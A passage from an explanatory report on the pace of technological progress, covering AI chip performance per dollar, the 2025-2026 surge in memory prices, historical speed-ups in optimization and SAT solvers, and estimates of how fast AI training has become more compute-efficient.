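The two studies do not show that progress sped up either. The older one implies growth of 29% to 36% a year and the newer one 36% to 66%, but the studies used different chips, weightings and units. Epoch AI still describes performance per dollar as doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and it includes the newest chips in that pattern. Its overview also reports that the H100 of 2022 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That is a doubling every year and a half, but it compares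 only two flagship products.

All these measures use peak speeds, and useful work can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips could therefore do almost 80% more of this work per unit of peak capacity than a year earlier.

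### The memory price rise of 2025 and 2026

The price of a gigabyte of DRAM, the standard type of memory, fell for decades, but the decline slowed long before the recent rise. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* used prices for 1957 to 2018 collected by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell by an average of 36% a year over the whole period, halving about every year and a half. From 2010 onward they fell by only 15% a year, so each halving took more than four years.

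Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends McCallum's data with monthly prices from Amazon since mid-2024. It records the lowest listed price per gigabyte in nominal dollars and can display prices adjusted for inflation. A typical buyer does not pay the lowest listed price. The data source also changed only months before prices began to rise, but the change cannot have created the increase, because other sources show it too.

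Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* (2026) compared average American prices for DDR5, the current generation of memory. A common 32-gigabyte kit cost $108 in August 2025 and $572 in August 2026. General inflation of a few percent barely affects this one-year comparison. Prices for DDR4, the previous generation, rose less, with one popular 32-gigabyte kit going from $105 to $281. Buchmann (2026), in *How much more expensive are RAM, SSDs and HDDs*, found a similar pattern at the Swiss retailer Digitec, where DDR5 cost 4.5 times as much as a year earlier and DDR4 2.5 times as much.

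The latest prices are still high. In October 2026, the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at the same speed cost $454, according to Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026). By the Black Friday sales, the lowest price was $430, according to Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026). The August figure of $572 was an average, so these lowest prices do not show that prices fell after August.

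Inflation matters more over longer periods. A 32-gigabyte DDR4 kit cost $94.99 in a promotion in November 2020, and the cheapest comparable kit cost $198 in October 2026, an increase of 108%. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter in those six years, so the real increase was about 65%.

On August 5, 2026, Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist who specialises in software performance, called the rise in memory prices a "historical anomaly" after decades of steady exponential decline. His charts showed memory back at its 2007 price per unit (TechSpot, 2026). If the charts use nominal dollars, memory was still at least a third cheaper in real terms in 2026 than in 2007, because consumer prices rose by more than half in between.

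A fivefold price increase could cancel almost two decades of decline only because prices had been falling slowly. Prices would fall to a fifth of their starting level in less than four years at 36% a year, and in about ten years at 15%. Lemire is right that the increase is exceptional, but the decline before it was not steady, because it had long been slowing.

### Why prices can rise while technology improves

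Sales figures suggest that memory prices rose because demand surged, not because factories were getting fewer gigabytes from the same materials and equipment. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), which draws on the market research firm TrendForce, reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers, shipped only a few percent more bits than in the previous quarter, and the third, Micron, shipped about 4% fewer. Companies building data centers wanted more memory than the factories could supply and were willing to pay more for it.

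Supply cannot respond quickly. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and they divide their limited capacity to process silicon wafers between ordinary memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the faster kind that AI chips use. According to Willison (2026), HBM used 2% of the wafers until recently and is expected to use 20% by the end of 2026. A gigabyte of HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If nothing else changed, this shift would leave 18% fewer wafers for ordinary memory and cut the total gigabytes produced by about 12%. According to Buchmann, new factories that could ease the shortage will not open before 2028.

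Each bit of DRAM came to cost more even as the technology improved. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers were adding capacity, moving to more advanced processes and shipping more bits. Their combined DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion, 4.7 times as much as a year earlier, mostly because of the higher price per bit.

Spot and contract prices for the same product can move in opposite directions. In spring 2026, the spot price of DDR5 memory, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, fell by nearly 30% in a month as distributors sold their stockpiles. But *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%* (Kundu, 2026) noted that contract prices, which cover most sales, were expected to rise by 58% to 63% over the quarter.

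Nobody knows how long the high prices will last. In TrendForce's main scenario, price increases fade during 2027 and prices fall in 2028, according to UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* (2026). The head of SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. TrendForce has been wrong about much shorter periods. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that at the end of October 2025, a month into the quarter, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 18% to 23%. The actual increase was more than twice as large.

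AI processors sell for far more than they cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips that four large designers produced in 2025 cost about $53 billion. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to the sales data. The comparison is rough because the larger figure includes a few more companies, but much of the difference is design costs and profit. If Nvidia accepted a lower profit margin, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in the hardware.

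High prices can also hide an improvement in performance. The H100 has about 3.2 times the performance of the A100, but in 2023 it cost about 2.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose by only 27%. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves look cheaper by comparison, because Epoch AI counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its own margin. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.33.

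Performance per dollar therefore depends on both technology and markets. It is the right measure for buyers deciding how much computing they can afford, and the rise in memory prices is a real setback for them. Judging whether engineers are still improving the hardware requires a measure that excludes prices, such as performance per watt. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an increase of 32% a year. For leading chips in general, Epoch AI reports growth of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but these figures disagree, because doubling every 2.7 years means growing by only 29% a year.

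### Better chips and more chips

The total performance buyers acquire is their spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold and quarterly spending rose 16-fold, so the performance bought each quarter rose 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

The growth in H100 and H200 sales came almost entirely from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 of these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, a 14-fold increase in 18 months. Their performance per dollar rose by only about 12% over the same period, because of a modest price cut and inflation. Across all major designers, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

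The largest AI computers combine tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If a computer always used the latest chips but their number stayed fixed, its peak performance would grow at the same rate. Faster growth requires more chips, which also need more electricity and more buildings.

AI developers have increased their spending much faster than chips have improved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Another two years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $640 billion a year, so investors and customers would have to supply 16 times as much money.

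## Do algorithms outside machine learning improve exponentially?

The most quoted example of progress in algorithms is a production-planning problem. One mathematician estimated that computers solved it 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. He credited about 1,000-fold of the gain to faster machines and about 43,000-fold to better algorithms.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The mathematician was Martin Grötschel, a German specialist in optimization. His example became well known in 2010, when the council of scientists that advises the US president used it in a report arguing that, in many areas, better algorithms had raised performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that this evidence came from a single type of problem, which may not be typical.

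Spread evenly over 15 years, the 1,000-fold gain in hardware speed is 1,000^(1/15), or about 1.6 times a year, which is a doubling every 18 months. The 43,000-fold gain from algorithms is about 2.0 times a year, which is a doubling every 12 months.

Grötschel's problem was a linear program. Solving one means finding the best values of many quantities, such as how much of each product to make each week, when the total cost and every constraint are weighted sums of those quantities. Grötschel's had about 1.6 million quantities and 400,000 constraints. Companies solve such problems with programs called solvers.

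Grötschel's figure of 82 years for the solution time in 1988 must be an estimate, because nobody could have measured it by 2003. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) appears to give the underlying measurements. Robert Bixby co-founded the companies that created two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. In late 2002 he ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on a then-modern PC, and it took a month to produce the answer.

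| Version of CPLEX | Time on the same PC | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives about 82 years. So the gain from algorithms was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain from hardware looks like a rule of thumb, since ten doublings at 18 months each give a factor of 1,024.

Speed grew by a factor of 2.0 a year before the 1997 result and 2.1 a year after it, which is very close to exponential. But these figures cover only one problem, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, judged that it was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups."

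The average linear program gained much less than Grötschel's. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which Bixby timed CPLEX on 677 linear programs. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speed-up was 2.3-fold, or 23% a year. For problems with more than 500,000 constraints, it was over 20-fold, or at least 2.1-fold a year. Grötschel's problem therefore improved at a rate similar to that of the largest problems.

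The trend did not continue after 2003. Bixby reports little progress in linear programming since 2004. Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same computer, taking the best time from each generation for each problem. The newer solvers were about nine times as fast, a gain of roughly 12% a year. Doubling every year would have made them about 500,000 times as fast. The researchers also picked problems that give existing solvers trouble, which if anything exaggerates the progress. Hardware progress slowed too, making the same programs only about 20 times as fast over the two decades, a gain of 16% a year.

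Progress may have sped up again since then. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a GPU solver roughly three to seven times as fast as its predecessor, depending on the accuracy required and on whether another program simplifies the problem first. It is hard to tell how much of such solvers' speed comes from algorithms and how much from hardware, because they rely on methods that suit GPUs.

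### Problems that need whole-number answers

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. This requirement makes the problem much harder to solve. A solver first ignores the requirement. If the resulting answer is 3.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into two subproblems, one with at most three aircraft and one with at least four, and repeats the process on each. It discards any subproblem that cannot beat the best whole-number answer found so far. Solvers also add "cutting planes", extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones.

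The longest records of steady exponential progress come from these solvers. Hernandez and Brown report that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 problems, with hardware held fixed. Bixby puts the total gain since 1991 at 1.3 million-fold, or a factor of 1.8 per year.

Averaging over many problems makes a record of solver speedups look smoother than progress on any one problem. Koch and colleagues list nine problems that they timed with old solvers on an old PC and with new solvers on a new one. The speedups range from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. On the problem with the largest speedup, the new solver examined only one subproblem, compared with 28,354 for the old solver.

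Even the average includes a large jump. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speed-up from one version of CPLEX to the next, when the developers added cutting planes and supporting features. Bixby dates this to 1998 and attributes it to a backlog of theory. Mathematicians had been publishing on cutting planes since the 1950s, but commercial solvers had made little use of their work, so the speed-up came partly from catching up on old research, which can't be repeated once the backlog is used up.

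The total also depends on how one measures it. Bixby's chart multiplies the speed-ups from each version of CPLEX to the next and reaches a 29,530-fold gain between 1991 and 2007, or 90% a year. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions that found a 68-fold gain, or 30% a year.

The direct comparison probably understates progress because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second limit, and researchers usually record an unsolved problem as taking exactly that long. But the larger total is also doubtful. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times of three versions on the same problems, then (t₁/t₂) × (t₂/t₃) = t₁/t₃, so multiplying the speedups between successive versions should give the same result as comparing the first version with the last. The totals can differ this much only if the set of problems, or the treatment of unsolved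 ones, changed between comparisons. In that case, no fixed set of problems became 29,530 times faster to solve.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a 780,000-fold gain from solvers by a 570,000-fold gain from hardware to get a 450 billion-fold speedup. If that were right, a problem that takes one second today would have taken about 14,000 years in the early 1990s. The hardware figure is far too high for the computers people usually run solvers on. Bixby estimates that new algorithms on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 algorithms on a new machine. Together with his 1.3 million-fold gain from algorithms, that implies a hardware gain of about 4,000-fold.

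Koch and colleagues measured the gain only on the 105 problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast, an improvement of 22% a year. Part of that gain came from hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems. But the 50-fold figure leaves out the largest gains, which were on problems that only the new solvers could finish. Of 240 newer test problems, the new solvers finished 149, in 104 seconds on average, that the old ones could not finish within a day even on the modern computer.

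Including the unsolved problems in the average can produce almost any growth rate. The next table shows the apparent speed-up on the 240 problems under different scoring rules, and the yearly rate each would imply over 20 years.

| Time limit | Time recorded for an unsolved problem | Apparent speed-up | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The limit | 37 | 20% |
| 1 hour | 10 times the limit | 226 | 31% |
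| 1 hour | 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 44% |
| 24 hours | The limit | 335 | 34% |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 | 45% |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 | 57% |

Published summaries are vague about the rate of improvement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates the combined gain from solvers and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to 32% to 74% a year over 25 years.

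According to Koch and colleagues, a difficult problem typically passes through three stages. A new algorithm makes it solvable, then better algorithms and hardware make it steadily faster to solve, and once it is easy, only hardware helps. In January 2008, for example, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle. One solved it in April 2009, after 139 days of computing. A later solver on a larger machine needed 16.5 hours, about 1/200 of the time. The step from unsolvable to solvable can't be expressed as a finite rate of improvement, though the later drop in solving time can.

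### Why a better algorithm is a step

The history of one small problem shows how algorithms improve. The problem, which Ulf Grenander posed in 1977, is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of n positive and negative numbers, such as a company's daily profits and losses. The obvious method adds up every run. There are about n²/2 runs with up to n numbers in each, so the work is proportional to n³.

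Grenander then reduced the work to n², which is possible because lengthening a run by one number takes only one extra addition. Michael Shamos reduced it to n·log₂(n) by repeatedly splitting the list in half. In 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that reads the list once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far. The table ignores constant factors.

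| Date | Work | 1,000 numbers | 1,000,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 billion | 1 billion billion |
| By 1979 | n² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| By 1979 | n·log₂(n) | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 1982 | n | 1,000 | 1 million |

Going from n² to n·log₂(n) divides the work by n/log₂(n), which gives the same 100-fold and 50,000-fold gains as quicksort in sorting. A programmer gets the whole gain by switching methods once, and it grows afterwards only if the lists get longer.

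One can still calculate an average growth rate, but it means little. The gain from n³ to n was complete by 1982, yet averaged over 1977 to 2019 it comes to 39% a year for an input of a thousand numbers, 93% for a million and 168% for a billion.

No later method could have done much better than Kadane's, because every method has to read each number at least once. Proofs of this kind, called lower bounds, show that some problems have almost no room left for improvement. Sorting by comparing pairs of items is another example. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, where n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. Sorting therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which for a million items is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19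 million, so no other method can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5%.

A lower bound applies only to methods that follow its assumptions. Counting sort avoids comparisons by tallying how often each value occurs. Its work is proportional to the number of items when the range of possible values is limited.

The largest improvements come from replacing a method whose work grows exponentially with the problem size, n. At a trillion operations a second, a method that needs 2^n operations would take about 40 billion years to solve a problem with n = 100. Doubling the computer's speed raises the n it can handle in a given time by just one, so if speed doubled every two years, n would rise by one every two years. A method that needs n³ operations would solve the n = 100 problem in a millionth of a second on the original computer.

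### A survey of 113 types of problem

To find out how common such steps are, Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem exactly, and counted an improvement only if it slowed the growth of worst-case work as n increases. For hardware, they used processors' scores from 1978 to 2017 on a standard set of test programs. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, puts the gain in those scores at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year.

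| Problem size n | Median improvement a year | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families barely improved at any problem size. Some of these had already reached the mathematical optimum, some may have attracted little attention, and some remain too hard for any computer. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a new algorithm replaced one whose work grew exponentially with n. The earlier draft counted 128 families and found almost the same percentages, so the results do not depend much on how the families are divided.

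Each of these yearly rates is an average over a few steps, as in the largest-sum example. The typical family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and one or two steps are too few to show whether a series is exponential. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth growth of hardware with the large but infrequent improvements in algorithms. Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades.

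Worst-case theory can also differ from practice. The theoretically fastest ways to multiply large tables of numbers have improved repeatedly since 1990, but their constant factors are so large that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for 65% of the families and found that this case is unusual. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* explains that in linear programming, the ellipsoid method guarantees an answer in reasonable time but has never worked well in practice, whereas modern versions of the simplex method lack the guarantee and perform superbly. The survey's measure would count the ellipsoid method's theoretical advance but miss most of the simplex method's practical improvement.

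### Logic puzzles, games and factoring

Grace examined working programs in six areas: logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes the solvers above) and machine learning. She estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had, and that progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years. The economist Robin Hanson has asked why two such different activities should advance at similar rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats Grace's estimate "with low confidence".

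Published examples may overstate progress because people tend to write about the algorithms that improved most. Grace took her physics examples from a report that argued for more funding of large simulations. In one example, algorithms sped up simulations of magnetic materials ten-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold for hardware. Competitions avoid some of this bias because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, improved by only 5% to 15% a year in the competitions of 2007 to 2011. Studies that chose SAT problems after the results were known found much faster progress.

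Whether growth looks exponential can also depend on the unit. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose by about 50 points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for perhaps half the gain. The ratings grew linearly, but a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 33% a year (10^(50/400) ≈ 1.33).

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year from the 1970s on, so it became about 300,000 times as large each year. That rate is almost no evidence of how fast algorithms improved, because the difficulty of factoring rises far more slowly than the number. Record setters also increased the computing they used about 10,000-fold after 1990.

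*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares algorithms and hardware directly. The researchers ran SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
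| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

Compared with old software on the old computer, new software on the same computer solved 33 more problems, and old software on a new computer solved 20 more. Upgrading both solved 122 more, far more than the sum of the separate gains, so there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between software and hardware. The experiment shows that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware on these problems. It cannot show whether either improved exponentially, because it covers only two dates and counts solved problems, which cannot exceed 200.

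### Allen, Kurzweil and Wirth's law

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argued in *MIT Technology Review* that running existing software on faster machines would not be enough. They said much more capable software would require a scientific understanding of human thought, which becomes harder to extend as it gets deeper. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software was also improving exponentially, and cited Grötschel's 43,000-fold gain as evidence.

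Grötschel's example shows how much faster computers solved a problem that mathematicians had already defined exactly. It does not answer Allen and Greaves, who doubted that anyone knew how to write the necessary programs. It was also out of date by 2011, since progress in linear programming had been slow for seven years. Kurzweil could have made a better case with mixed-integer solvers, which were still improving quickly. But Allen and Greaves also had no series of measurements to show that software progress was slower than exponential.

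Many computer users, by contrast, have the impression that software gets slower. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, argued in 1995 that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, a complaint now known as Wirth's law. He pointed out that a text editor needed about 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970 and that editors 25 years later needed 100 times as much. That is growth of about 20% a year in memory use, which doesn't show how much running time changed.

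Wirth's complaint is compatible with rapid progress in algorithms. If a program's central algorithm becomes ten times as efficient but developers give it twenty times as much work, users wait twice as long on the same machine. Old code does not slow down by itself, however. One CPLEX method, which plans flows through networks, apparently did not change between the 2000 and 2019 versions. Koch and colleagues timed it in both versions on the same modern PC, and it took an average of 56 seconds in each. It took 121 seconds when they kept the rest of the PC busy with other work.

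## How fast has AI training become more efficient, and is the gain due to better algorithms?

Training is the stage at which a neural network learns from data. By most estimates, the compute needed to train a network to a given level of performance falls severalfold each year, faster than hardware price-performance improves. The estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, though, and much of the measured gain may come from larger budgets and better data rather than new algorithms.

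### Estimates for 2012 to 2023

Researchers usually estimate efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking the compute needed to reach it. Using this method, Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency in image recognition rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Because the rate depends heavily on the level chosen, some researchers instead use data from many models to fit an equation relating performance to compute and release date. As ansonwhho's blog post explains, this averages over all levels, but it needs a lot of data and assumes that a particular formula links performance to compute.

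The best-known estimate for language models came from such an equation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues, analyzed hundreds of models and found that the required compute halved about every 8 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives this as a gain of 2.8 times a year and puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. These two figures do not quite match, because 22,000-fold over 11 years is 2.5 times a year.

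Ho assumed the steady rate. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, he explained that he had modeled software progress as growing exponentially and depending only on the date. The equation also treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, which they are not. Ho reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

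### Estimates for newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 sets of test questions into one capability number for each model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A developer who wants to match a rise of Δb with compute alone must multiply F by e^(Δb/k), so this factor is the gain in efficiency.

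To find k, the researchers needed families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. The table shows the result using each family's own k.

| Model family | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
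|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Because k divides the exponent, a modest change in k has a large effect. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range of efficiency gains runs from a factor of 1 per year, which means no progress, to a factor of 50.

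*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures for 2023 to 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It scores models on an index that averages ten widely used tests. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the logarithms gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

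The higher figure depends heavily on one score level, 45 points, where the line covers only seven months of 2025 and implies a gain of 30,000 times a year. Without that level, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25, while the median barely changes.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in an online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such widely varying results show the method to be unreliable. He also blamed two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Rerunning the analysis without those models gave gains of 44 and 16 times a year, and Shah withdrew his objection about them. He still considered the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

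Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing result. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers seek results that no model has reached, because followers know the goal is attainable and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute that went into BERT, which DistilBERT needed in order to exist.

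| Estimate | Measure of performance | Kind of progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | One image-recognition score | Catch-up to a 2012 result | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Prediction of text | Average over many models | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores | Frontier, without distilled models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Combined test scores | Catch-up, with distilled models | 16 to 60 |

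The newer estimates also cover more kinds of improvement. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning methods improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although reasoning models cost more to run. Few companies publish how much compute they use for post-training, so none of the estimates captures it fully.

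### Removing improvements one at a time

All these estimates use models that developers happened to release. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A component's compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed with the older version divided by the compute needed with the modern one.

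| Newer component | Function | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Adjusts the network during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 |

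The components helped even less when combined. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with older normalization, position encoding, activation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency gain for the modern version, but the researchers measured only 1.33-fold. When they compared the modern version with an LSTM, an older design, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

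A likely reason is that modern components work well together. Putting one old part into a modern network can hurt performance more than that part did in its original network, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, however. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from comparing curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

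Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for three improvements they did not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text; 3 for better data; and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the measured gain of 7.9 gives about 76, still far less than 22,000.

### Advantages that grow with compute

The missing gain may appear only in larger models. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language before 2017, read text one piece at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory, which they update at each step. The Transformer, which replaced them, compares each piece of text directly with the earlier ones, so it doesn't have to preserve information through many updates.

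Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. Text is partly unpredictable, so they first subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. They then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

Here C is the number of operations used in training. Ten times as much compute cuts the LSTM's excess loss by 14% and the Transformer's by 19%, so the gap in efficiency widens as models improve. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

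The exponents show how fast the gap widens. Suppose an old method's excess loss falls as C^(−a) and a new method's as C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). Dividing by C gives the advantage of the new method, which is proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The Retro Transformer has b = 0.089, so its exponent relative to the LSTM is 0.33. Because the two Transformers have nearly the same b, the components introduced after 2017 give almost the same advantage at any scale.

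The gain from changing how developers divide their compute also depended on scale. Developers can use more compute to train a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or to train it on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, or about tenfold each in this example. Their recommendation is known as Chinchilla scaling, after a model they trained.

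Kaplan's rule came from small models, where its error wastes little compute. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the waste, assuming that Chinchilla scaling is correct. By their formula, following Kaplan's rule wastes almost nothing at 10^19 operations, but uses 1.9 times as much compute as necessary at 10^21 and 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22, the level they use for 2023.

Extending the curves to that level gives the following gains over an LSTM. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

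| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain averages 2.1 times a year over 11 years, which compounds to a figure 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better text splitting, errors in the exponents or many small untested improvements could explain the difference.

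*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the researchers' earlier version, describes an extrapolation to 2025, and Epoch AI put the resulting total at over 20,000-fold. That total seemed to leave no gap, but it included two more years of growth in compute than the 2024 study covered.

### Measured progress without new discoveries

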